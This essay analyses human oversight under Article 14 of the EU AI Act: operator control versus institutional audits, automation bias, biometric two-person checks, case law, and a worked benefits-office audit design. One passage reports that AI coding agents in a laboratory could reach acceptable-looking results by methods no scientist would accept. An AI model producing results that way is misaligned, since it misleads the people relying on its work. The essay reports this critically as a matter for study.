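Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, paragraph 1 requires providers to build systems that people "can" oversee effectively. Similarly, a car maker must fit brakes that can stop the car, but it has still complied if an owner brakes too late. On this view, a provider that supplies a well-designed system has met its obligation, however carelessly caseworkers use it.

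The rest of the wording supports the same reading. Paragraph 1 concerns natural persons' oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", which suggests someone monitoring the system as it runs rather than an auditor who arrives months later. The abilities listed in paragraph 4 all relate to the AI system, not to other overseers.

The drafting history also supports this position. In 2023 Parliament wanted paragraph 1 to allow for "thorough investigation after an incident", and Laux thought those words might bring second-degree oversight within the article. The final version of paragraph 1 does not contain them. A court could reasonably infer that the legislature considered the idea and dropped it.

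Paragraph 5 supports a similar inference. It requires two people to confirm a biometric match, so the legislature evidently knew how to demand a second person and did so for only one kind of system. Requiring checks that the article doesn't state could also be unfair to providers, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching their obligations. Under EU law, rules that carry penalties should be clear, so it would be hard to justify fining a company for failing to arrange an audit that the article never mentions.

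### The case for

The phrase about the period of use does not rule out reviewing decisions after they are made. An unemployment benefit system may be in use for six years, so someone who reviews Monday's refusals on Friday is still working while the system is in use. Auditors are also natural persons, and two of the abilities in paragraph 4 arguably suit them better than they suit a caseworker: detecting anomalies, which often show up only across many decisions, and reversing an output, which a person can do after the event.

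The removal of Parliament's wording on investigation doesn't prove much either. Parliament also wanted paragraph 1 to require that overseers have enough support, authority and AI literacy. Article 14 leaves these requirements out, but Article 26 covers support and authority, and Article 4 covers literacy. Investigation may have been moved in the same way, because the final Act makes providers investigate serious incidents and requires high-risk systems to keep logs. In any case, the Court of Justice relies mainly on a law's wording, context and purpose, so an ambiguous deletion is unlikely to settle the matter.

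Oversight under paragraph 2 is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and a caseworker who confirms every output does neither. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard. In their view, a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures worked. The same reasoning applies to the other abilities, since an office cannot know that its caseworkers interpret the output correctly unless somebody checks their interpretations.

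Paragraph 3 offers the most practical basis in the article for an institutional check. Under it, the provider identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, and nothing limits these to the individual caseworker. A provider could require in its instructions that a second person reread 20 confirmed refusals a week. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions, so the office could choose who did the rereading and when, but could not skip it. The measures must also match the system's risks. If a provider's own tests showed that caseworkers working alone missed half of the wrongful refusals, the provider would struggle to justify identifying no further measure.

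Paragraph 5 also fits this reading. It requires the measures in paragraph 3 to ensure that the two-person rule is followed, so the Act itself treats one overseer's check on another as an oversight measure.

These arguments easily show that Article 14 allows institutional checks, but they only partly support the claim that it requires them. The most defensible reading is probably that a provider must have evidence that people can oversee its system effectively, and must identify an institutional check where they cannot do so without one. The word "can" is an obstacle to a stricter reading, and so is commercial pressure, because a customer has to pay for the weekly rereading and a rival provider may leave it out of its instructions.

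### Automation bias and the problem of proof

Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this problem for automation bias. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Commission included automation bias in the first draft in April 2021, and the drafting history does not explain why no other bias appears. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the choice reflects a preference for human autonomy, since Article 14 focuses more on overseers who wrongly follow a system than on those who wrongly reject its advice. But a caseworker who wrongly overrides a recommendation to pay harms the claimant as much as one who confirms a wrongful refusal.

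The Act also places the duty on providers, who control only some of the causes of the bias. They must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but research links it to workload, training, tiredness and accountability as well as to the design of the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as simply notifying people that the bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14 together with the requirement in Article 26 that overseers be competent, and conclude that deployers must also enable awareness where they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, and it makes sense to put the duty on whoever sets the caseworker's targets.

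Proving a breach is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely reveals a bias. Recreating an office's work as an experiment would cost too much for most legal cases, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. The Court of Justice rarely establishes facts for itself. In past cases where the science was uncertain, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

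The office would hold most of the evidence. A claimant can't see how long the caseworker spent on other people's files. Reviewing caseworkers also creates records that an opponent could use against the office, so enforcement that depended on proving bias might discourage the checks that would reduce it. A regulator could avoid this by treating the failure to assess oversight as the breach, and Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about effectiveness would support that approach.

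Laux and Ruschemeier also point to a gap for systems that are exempt from the high-risk category. One exemption covers a tool that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define proper review, and the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Automation bias could lead such a tool to influence the assessment even if the provider did not intend it to. They propose that a provider claiming the exemption should first have to check its system against the safeguard on automation bias in Article 14.

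### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that plainly rules out relying on a single overseer. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in recorded street footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in Recital 73 of the final Act is that a wrong match has serious consequences.

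The same recital makes the rule fairly easy to satisfy. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's log to record both verifications. Two officers on the same shift could therefore comply. Nothing expressly stops the second from knowing what the first decided. Such knowledge led several fingerprint examiners to repeat one another's mistake about Brandon Mayfield. A court might, however, read "separately" as requiring the second person to work without knowing the first's decision.

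The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. Police must follow it until a law exempts them. But police forces and border authorities are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification, since data protection law tightly restricts private use, so broad national exemptions could mean that the rule rarely applies.

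In democratic theory, the case for the second person is strongest in exactly these fields. Madison and Braithwaite both recommend checks because people with power may misuse it, and few officials have more power over an individual than one who can arrest or deport her. Other checks are also weaker here. Asylum seekers have no vote, and a person whom the state has wrongly deported would struggle to attend her own appeal. The Act also lets police leave sensitive operational data out of their reports, which limits the publicity that Bentham relied on.

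The exception has a sensible purpose. Suppose an officer working alone at night gets a match for a missing child at a railway station. If she has to wait for a colleague to verify it, the child may be gone. But the second person can work for another organisation, so a duty officer elsewhere could check the images within minutes. A national law could also let the first officer act at once and require the second verification within a few hours. The need to act quickly would easily justify an exemption for real emergencies, but not one for an entire police force because second reviewers cost money.

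Some safeguards remain even where a law waives the rule. Under Article 26, in the version on the European Commission's website, police who search recorded material for a particular suspect must get authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They must also document each use, report on their use every year, and never base a decision that harms someone solely on the output. But they need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence. So in a case like the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the Act might not require a judge to approve the search or a second officer to confirm the match.

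### Checks elsewhere in the Act

Other articles supply some of what Article 14 lacks, though most of them check the provider or the system and leave the overseers alone.

| Article | Check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider identifies, tests for and reduces risks throughout the system's life. | It covers only risks that design or technical information can reduce. |
| 17 | The provider runs a quality management system that allocates responsibility among managers and staff. | It stops at the provider's own organisation. |
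| 26 | The deployer appoints competent overseers, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months. | It contains no duty to review the overseers' decisions. |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. | The deployer writes its own assessment, and no authority has to approve it. |
| 31, 43 | An independent notified body assesses certain systems. | Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. |
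| 72 | The provider collects data on the system in use and evaluates whether it still complies. | Much depends on what deployers report. |
| 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents and ask for tests. | They need a reason to look at a particular system. |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. | The complainant has no right to a ruling on her own case. |
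| 86 | An affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | She has no right under this article to have the decision changed. |

Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system meets all the requirements in its part of the Act, including that people can oversee it effectively. A provider probably couldn't test that without having people oversee the system. For example, it might give 30 caseworkers a set of files with planted errors and count how many they found. Laux saw no duty to test overseers in the 2021 proposal, but one could argue that Article 9 requires at least a modest test before sale and that Article 72 requires providers to continue evaluating afterwards. Neither article would cover bonuses for quickly confirming the system's outputs, because the provider can't remove these by changing the design.

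Article 27 comes closest to requiring a deployer to design an institution. It covers bodies governed by public law and private companies that provide public services (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*), so a public benefits office has to comply. Before first use, the office must describe how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. The office could not safely leave those parts blank, but writing "the team leader deals with any concerns" might be enough, even though nobody there would review a confirmed refusal unless somebody complained.

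The provider studies the system, and the claimant can ask about her own decision, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to review a sample of what caseworkers confirm. A defender of operator control could cite the table to argue that the legislature put its institutional checks in nine or so other articles, so there is less reason to read more of them into Article 14. That is a fair point about drafting, but it does not fill the gap between the provider's duties and the claimant's rights.

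### Who escapes outside assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including public benefits. The company that sells the unemployment system therefore decides whether caseworkers can oversee it effectively, and a regulator reviews that decision only later, if at all.

Biometrics is the exception, but only a partial one. A provider that has fully applied the official technical standards can still assess its own system. Otherwise it needs a notified body and can generally pick which one, much as the factories in Gujarat picked their auditors. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, however, the market surveillance authority does the assessment. This is closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, because the provider can't choose a lenient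 assessor.

Whether AI in a regulated product needs outside assessment depends on the law covering that product. A tool that detects bleeding in head scans will usually need assessment by a notified body, but some manufacturers of other products can assess themselves if they apply the relevant standards. Nobody yet knows how many systems will avoid outside assessment altogether. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, but the estimate does not separate the two groups. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves inadequate and notified bodies have enough capacity.

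Even where a notified body is involved, it checks the provider, not the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's technical documentation and its quality management system for design, development and testing. It may therefore assess the company that made the scanning tool without meeting any of the radiologists who use it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

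*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not change Articles 9, 14, 26 and 31. Most of its changes to the surrounding articles reduce paperwork or give smaller companies more leeway. For example, deployers can refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it in their fundamental rights assessment, and authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents through the market surveillance authority.

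The amended Article 4 matters more for overseers. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This should not lower the standard for caseworkers who oversee a high-risk system, because Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

One amendment allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Another amendment adds to the outside checks on such products by requiring their conformity assessment to cover the provider's quality management system and include continuing surveillance of it.

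The new Article 4a also makes it easier to audit an office. It lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. A benefits office could use it to check whether its caseworkers confirm more wrongful refusals for disabled claimants, a pattern that no single file would reveal. But the article expressly creates no obligation to look for such bias.

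### Laws that spell the checks out

The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps for deliveries, taxi rides and similar services, is much more specific than the AI Act. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how workers are affected by decisions that the platforms' automated systems make or support. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

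The directive also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining overseers for doing their job, including overriding the system. This protection addresses the fear that kept Polish employment advisers from changing classifications. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. The AI Act gives none of these protections to an unemployed claimant whose caseworker confirms a faulty recommendation.

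Under the Digital Services Act, an audit firm may not audit the same large platform for more than ten consecutive years, may not have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Platforms must respond to the auditor's recommendations in writing and justify any they reject. But ten years is a long time to depend on one client, and the platform still chooses the next auditor. EU law on medical devices is stricter in one respect, because a notified body's lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent but sets no limit of this kind.

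These laws support both sides of the argument over Article 14. They show that the EU can write precise institutional checks when it wants them, which makes it harder to read unwritten ones into a general article. But the Platform Work Directive places its two-yearly evaluations under the heading of human oversight, so the EU does not use the term only for a person with an override button. The AI Act covers both surgical robots and benefits decisions, so it could not easily set one audit schedule for all systems, but it could have required every deployer to set its own.

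### Human review in the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 concerned the limits on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it, even though the bank could decide otherwise.

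Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A benefits office whose caseworkers confirm practically all of the system's results may therefore need specific legal authority for automated decisions, with safeguards such as the right to contest them. To show that its caseworkers really decide, the office needs records of how they handle files and how often they change the result. This gives it a reason to keep evidence that it might otherwise prefer not to create. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission has proposed amendments to data protection law that remain under negotiation, so the rule could change.

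*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, strengthened the rights of people affected by automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and it linked this right to her ability to contest the decision. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. The ruling helps claimants find the system's mistakes, but the explanation would not show them whether the human reviewer had opened the file.

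The most useful ruling for the institutional reading came earlier, in *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022). It concerned a directive under which police units screen air passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people picked out by the automated screening were false matches. The directive already required a person to review each match, but the Court also demanded clear rules and objective criteria to guide reviewers, so that they would treat like cases alike and avoid discrimination. It required records of the processing so that the authorities could check its lawfulness, as well as supervision by the data protection authorities and access to a court that could examine the criteria and the evidence.

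The Court's approach is very close to institutionalised distrust, although the Court did not use the term. It trusted human reviewers enough to prefer their conclusion to the machine's, but it required rules, records and outside scrutiny for their work. The ruling also concerned law enforcement and border control, where Article 14 allows exceptions to its two-person rule. It does not settle what Article 14 means, because the Court was interpreting a different law, which allowed surveillance of almost every air passenger and was therefore more intrusive than a benefits system. Still, the Court based its requirements on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, which also bind a benefits office that applies EU law, and a lawyer arguing for checks on overseers would probably cite this case first.

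### Required, permitted and missing

The law requires a benefits office to appoint competent overseers and support them, monitor the system, assess its effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions. Articles 9 and 14 are better read as also requiring the provider to have evidence that people can oversee the system effectively. The law requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, or where the provider's instructions require one. It does not require the office to rotate caseworkers or their auditors. Member states may also decide to what extent public bodies can be fined, so an office that breaks the rules might not be fined.

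The law permits almost everything Laux recommends. An office can audit confirmations, use reviewers from another team and publish what they find. National parliaments can probably make such checks compulsory for public offices. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, but that member states cannot add to the duties of providers, which are fully harmonised. Article 26 supports the view that national law can add to deployers' duties, because it preserves their other duties under national law. Member states may also give workers better protection when employers use AI. The provision that allows this appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

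Offices have to be careful about how they check, however, because a checking tool can itself be a high-risk AI system. A recital to the Act suggests that a tool need not be high-risk if, for example, it compares a teacher's marks with her usual pattern and flags oddities. But Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate workers' performance, so an office that bought one to grade its caseworkers would need human oversight of that system too.

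The AI Act contains no general duty to review overseers' decisions, and no rule that someone other than the provider should choose the notified body in ordinary cases. It creates no right of appeal for claimants, who depend on national law or, if the decision was in substance automated, on data protection law. It also leaves unsolved the problem that Carney's rulings exposed. If a tribunal finds that an unemployment system miscalculates part-time workers' income, the office may have to alert the provider and the regulator and stop using the system, but the Act does not require it to reopen the refusals it has already sent out.

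## Applying the institutional reading in a benefits office

Since the AI Act does not make an office reopen old refusals, much depends on how the office designs its own oversight. Suppose a city starts using an AI system in 2028, once Article 14 applies, to flag housing benefit claims from people who seem to earn too much to qualify. A caseworker reviews each flag and either confirms it and refuses the claim, or overturns it and pays the claim. The system is high-risk because it helps decide who is eligible for a public benefit.

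In the first three months the system flags 1,000 claims, and 300 of the flags are wrong. The caseworkers overturn half of the wrong flags and keep all the correct ones. That leaves 850 refused claims, 150 of which should have been paid.

### Capable caseworkers and nothing else

Under bare operator control, the city trains its caseworkers, gives them a clear screen and a working "overturn" button, and does nothing more. This is enough to get 150 people their money on time, which no audit or appeal can do.

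About 18 per cent of the refusals are wrong, but it is nobody's job to find that out. The manager sees that her caseworkers overturned 15 per cent of the flags, and if she reads a few of those files, she will find that they were right each time. She would reasonably conclude that they oversee the system well.

The share of flags that caseworkers confirm would not help her either. The EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which could mean the system was very good or the officers had stopped thinking about its recommendations. The city's 85 per cent confirmation rate is just as ambiguous until someone rereads the files.

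### The same office with checks

An institutional design keeps the caseworkers and adds people who check them. In the table, "optional" means the AI Act does not require the city to take that measure, although national law might.

| Task | Who does it and when | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the system | The head of benefits assesses its effects on fundamental rights before first use. | Required |
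| Test the justification | The city's auditors try the system out with caseworkers on old files, and the council votes on the results. | Optional |
| Review flags | Competent, trained caseworkers with the authority to overturn a flag read each file before a refusal goes out. | The city must appoint such people; whether they must read every file depends on the provider's instructions |
| Inform claimants | The office tells claimants that it uses AI and explains a decision on request. | Required |
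| Audit the reviewers | Two auditors from outside the benefits office reread 200 confirmed flags every three months. | Optional, unless the provider's instructions require it |
| Hear appeals | A clerk who took no part in the decision looks at it again, and then a tribunal. | A matter for national law, and sometimes data protection law |
| Rotate | Each auditor serves a single six-year term, and one of the two leaves every three years. | Optional |
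| Publish | The auditors publish error rates and the city's response twice a year. | Optional |
| Reopen old cases | The head of audit orders a wider review if more than 10 of the 200 refusals are wrong. | Optional |

Appeals depend on the duty to inform claimants, which is easy to overlook. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary published by Data Protection Report, gives this duty and competent oversight as examples of what deployers must do.

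The head of benefits chose the system and probably wants it to succeed, so she should not be the only person who judges whether it works. The EDPS also favours public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. Because the head of benefits has a stake in the system, the council's audit committee appoints the auditors. The two auditors serve overlapping six-year terms, so one always has at least three years' experience, and neither can be reappointed. The caseworkers do not rotate, because they would lose what they know about local employers and landlords, and because the audit already exposes their mistakes to someone else.

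The auditors should decide each claim from the file alone, without seeing the flag or the caseworker's decision. If every file were a refused claim, they would know the decision anyway, so the city can mix in 40 claims that caseworkers approved after overturning a flag. Auditing these claims also shows whether caseworkers are overturning flags too easily.

The auditors also need the power to compel action. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The city's head of audit can therefore order a wider review, not just recommend one.

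### What appeals find and what audits find

Suppose that 20 per cent of the 150 people who were wrongly refused appeal, and that 80 per cent of them win. Then 30 people appeal and 24 get their money, which leaves 126 without the money they are owed.

Appeals help those 24 people more than any audit would, because they get paid as a result. But appeals are a badly misleading guide to how the office is doing. The manager sees 24 reversals among 850 refusals, less than 3 per cent, when the true error rate is about six times as high.

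An audit of 200 confirmed flags should find about 35 errors (200 × 150 ÷ 850) if the auditors recognise every error they see. The number will usually fall between 26 and 44, depending on which flags are sampled. Even 26 is far above the limit of ten that triggers a wider review.

The sample can also show what the errors have in common. Suppose the income limit is €1,100 a month and a claimant earns €250 a week. She averages €1,083 a month over the year, so she qualifies. But in a month with five paydays she receives €1,250, and the system treats this as a pay rise and flags her claim. The flag looks right to a caseworker who sees only one file and a monthly total.

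Suppose that 200 of the 850 refusals went to people paid weekly, and that 120 of these were wrong. The other 650 contain the remaining 30 wrong refusals. The auditors' sample would then include about 47 people paid weekly, about 28 of them wrongly refused, and 153 others, only about seven of them wrongly refused. With 60 per cent of refusals wrong in one group and under 5 per cent in the other, the auditors would hardly need a statistical test to see that the errors were concentrated among people paid weekly.

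An alert appeals clerk might notice the same thing, since most of the 24 successful appeals would come from people paid weekly. But she would not know how many of them the office had refused, and she might see very few of their cases if people in insecure jobs appeal less often.

Finding the pattern does not pay anybody, though. If the city reads the audit report and does nothing, 126 people are still without their money. Even if it corrects the errors in the sample, about 96 remain. It has to reopen the other refusals of people paid weekly, about 153 files, and then only about 19 wrongful refusals are left. (If the auditors and the people who reread the files miss one error in five, about 41 are left.)

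The city should also have the provider correct the income calculation. If caseworkers missed half of the wrong flags in both groups, the payday mistake caused 240 of the original 300. Correcting it would leave about 60 wrong flags over the next three months, and caseworkers who still missed half of them would let through 30 wrongful refusals instead of 150.

### Who could have prevented the payday mistake

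The caseworker was the last person to handle each wrong flag, but others were better placed to prevent it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that builders and deployers share responsibility for oversight, and that an organisation cannot create it just by placing a person next to the system. They studied a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing whether AI coding agents could do ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept. A tool that flags claims has far less freedom than such an agent, so not all of their advice applies to a benefits office. Their division of the work between builders and deployers does apply, and it fits the Act's split between provider and deployer quite well.

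On their account, someone can usefully intervene only if she knows what the system can do, can see what it is doing and has some control over it. The system's builders provide much of this. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. A caseworker who clicked on "€1,250" and saw five payslips would probably spot the mistake in seconds. Passi and Singh also warn builders against showing everything, because the one item that matters is hard to find on a screen full of raw detail.

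As the deployer, the city has to give caseworkers enough time and decide in advance who may halt the system or demand that the provider rerun a batch of claims. Passi and Singh also want deployers to insist on access to logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt a system, since "auditability should not depend on vendor goodwill". For the city, this means putting both rights in the purchase contract, because the provider will have good reason to delay if the city asks for them only after the auditors have found 35 errors.

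Another of their points is that, in the laboratory, an agent could reach an acceptable-looking result by a method that no scientist would accept. Similarly, the office might refuse a claimant because of a pay rise she never had, when her savings made her ineligible anyway. An auditor who looked only at the outcome would mark this refusal as correct, but the claimant received a false reason and might waste her appeal on disproving it. The auditors should therefore record such cases separately.

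### What official guidance supports

The EDPS comes closest to recommending the whole design. It wants regular outside audits of the overseers as well as the system. These would check how far the overseers rely on the system's output, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, and whether their workplace encourages them to disagree with it. The EDPS also wants organisations to collect feedback from the people affected, through appeals and anonymous reports, and use it to find patterns.

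It is more cautious about sampling, which may come too late to prevent harm and may not help people outside the sample. It therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny where the risk is higher, and a clear process for using the findings to change the system and the training. After the first audit, the city could follow this advice by drawing more files from people paid weekly, as long as the auditors allow for that when they calculate the overall error rate.

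Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives an example much like the city's in its guide to Article 14, in which a system proposes how much aid to give families in need. AESIA recommends that an official validate each proposal. It advises against relying on people who can only reverse the system's actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. These recommendations are mostly about operator control. AESIA even places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system, which is how a caseworker becomes a moral crumple zone.

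The same guide also makes institutional recommendations. AESIA wants managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors to take part in governing the system, and organisations to test what staff have learned from their training. The system should record both what it proposed and what the official decided. Without that record, the city could not pick out the confirmed flags for its auditors. The guide is not binding, and it does not specify how independent the auditors should be or what they should reread.

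The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave oversight to later guidelines, so they do not help the city decide whether catching half of the wrong flags is good enough. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft was originally due on 2 February and was open for comment until 23 June, with no clear date for a final version.

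### The unfinished technical standards

Technical standards may matter more than any of this guidance. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a standards seller's page, explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A provider that followed a cited standard on human oversight would therefore have a strong defence if accused of breaching Article 14, so an undemanding standard would probably lead most providers to do little.

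CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting such a standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, released an English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the oversight standard as still under development, while the quality management standard has already come out.

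The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, gives some support to the institutional reading. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Its drafters evidently think that reviewing what a system has done can count as human oversight, which weakens the argument that Article 14 concerns only people who watch the system as it runs. The draft also has clauses on overload, on reviewing who has been given oversight tasks, and on "testing for automation bias", which is separate from the clause on awareness of that bias.

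These clauses could still require much less than the checks the city's auditors carry out. Retrospective review might mean only that a caseworker reviews the system's past outputs, while nobody reviews her decisions. A provider might test for automation bias once, with volunteers in a laboratory, and never in a busy office. The only clause on independence between reviewers covers remote biometric identification, where the Act already requires two people. If the final standard follows the same plan, the city will probably still be free to decide whether its auditors are independent.

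ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a separate, international draft standard intended for organisations of every type. It was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Laux said in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the ISO standard was not near completion, and comments on a draft can lead to a lot of rewriting. The guidance would help a city that wants to carry out oversight well, but it would not give a provider the legal advantage of a European standard cited in the Official Journal.

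### Checklists and tests

Without a finished standard, an inspector who visits the city must decide for herself what to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. At one extreme, she uses a checklist to confirm that caseworkers have been told about automation bias, that they have had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. At the other, she has caseworkers oversee the system for a set period and measures whether they notice its errors and correct them properly.

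Laux similarly contrasts two sheets of paper with a real test of overseers. The city's office would pass the checklist with or without auditors, since the caseworkers, the training and the button are the same. Only a test would show that the caseworkers fail to catch half of the wrong flags.

AESIA suggests a practical way to run such a test. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the city uses it before launch and in later training. In AESIA's aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and the official has to notice this and enter the right range. If ten of the city's caseworkers each received 20 wrong flags among a larger number of correct ones, and did as well as they later do at work, they would catch about 100 of the 200. The city would then know about the problem before anyone lost money.

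People probably look harder when they know they are being tested, so the result may overstate how well they usually check. Airport security partly solves this with software, described by the EDPS, that inserts pictures of fictional threats into real X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she missed one. AESIA would keep forced errors out of live systems because they could cause real errors. That is plainly right for an insulin pump, its other example. But in a benefits office, no real person would lose a home over an invented claim, so the city could mix a few into the ordinary queue, provided that the software stops any letters or payments.

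Langer and colleagues point out that testing requires people who know how to run such studies, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test. A new version of the system or a change of staff might require another one. Some requirements, especially fairness, also lack an agreed right answer.

They also see a danger in having no concrete standard, because almost any arrangement could then count as compliant. An organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. The city can guard against this by setting written targets before launch, such as caseworkers catching at least 80 per cent of planted errors and no more than 5 per cent of refusals being wrong. If it misses those targets, it can't easily pretend that it was aiming for something else.

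Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems sensible for inspectors, who can't run an experiment in every office. But the city's checklist would give a clear result that was wrong, so it wouldn't lead to a test. Inspectors would do better to ask every office for some evidence of how its overseers perform, even a small sample of reread files, and to save full tests for offices where that evidence is bad or missing.

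### What it costs

If rereading a file takes half an hour and an auditor costs €40 an hour, the audit of 240 files takes 120 hours, and reopening the 153 other refusals of people paid weekly takes another 77. This costs about €7,900 in total and corrects about 107 refusals that appeals would have missed, at roughly €75 each. If the errors had no common cause, the city would have to reread all 650 refusals outside the sample, which would raise the total to about €17,800, or €140 for each of the 126 corrections. Either cost per correction is small compared with a few months of lost housing benefit, but the city pays for the corrections, while claimants lose money from the errors.

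Defenders of operator control could spend the same money on giving caseworkers more time. The 197 hours would add nearly 12 minutes for each of the 1,000 flags, and any error the caseworkers caught would never reach a claimant. However, to leave only 19 people wrongly refused after appeals, caseworkers would have to catch more than 92 per cent of the wrong flags, up from 50 per cent now. More time might achieve that if they miss errors because they are rushed, but not if the screen hides the payslips. The city also could not tell whether the extra time had helped unless somebody reread some of the files. A fair compromise would be to audit heavily in the first year, use what the auditors learn to improve the caseworkers' job, and then shrink the sample.

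A smaller sample is still useful. An audit of 50 refusals would find about nine errors, usually between four and 14. The city could not calculate its exact error rate, but it would know the rate was well above the 3 per cent that appeals suggest.

### Small offices and private firms

A small town might get 40 flags a year and have two caseworkers who share an office. At the same rates, it would send out 34 refusals, six of them wrong. It cannot appoint a separate audit team, and there would be little point in doing so. It could instead swap files with a neighbouring town, whose caseworkers would reread all 34 refusals in 17 hours.

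Six errors are too few to reveal most patterns, so the town also has to rely on the provider. If 100 such towns use the same system and report their corrections, the provider has about 600 errors to study. The Act already requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use, which spreads the cost of this monitoring across the towns.

Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department will be unsure whether they are obeying the law, and may avoid AI as a result. That would be a loss where the system makes better decisions than the people it assists. Regulators therefore have good reason to publish ready-made tests and simple sampling plans, and to accept a modest check from a small firm. The concern is a weaker reason to accept no check, because a wrongful rejection harms a person as much whether the firm is small or large.

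Private firms can fairly object to parts of the city's design. An employer that uses AI to choose whom to interview has no council to vote on the system and no general duty to explain itself to the public. It may not want competitors to see its error rates. It also has no rules for deciding who deserved an interview, so an auditor would find fewer clear mistakes. Langer and colleagues expect that oversight requirements may be stricter in the public sector, and there is a good case for this, because a claimant cannot take her claim to another city. The employer could reasonably skip the vote and show its results to workers' representatives or a regulator instead of publishing them.

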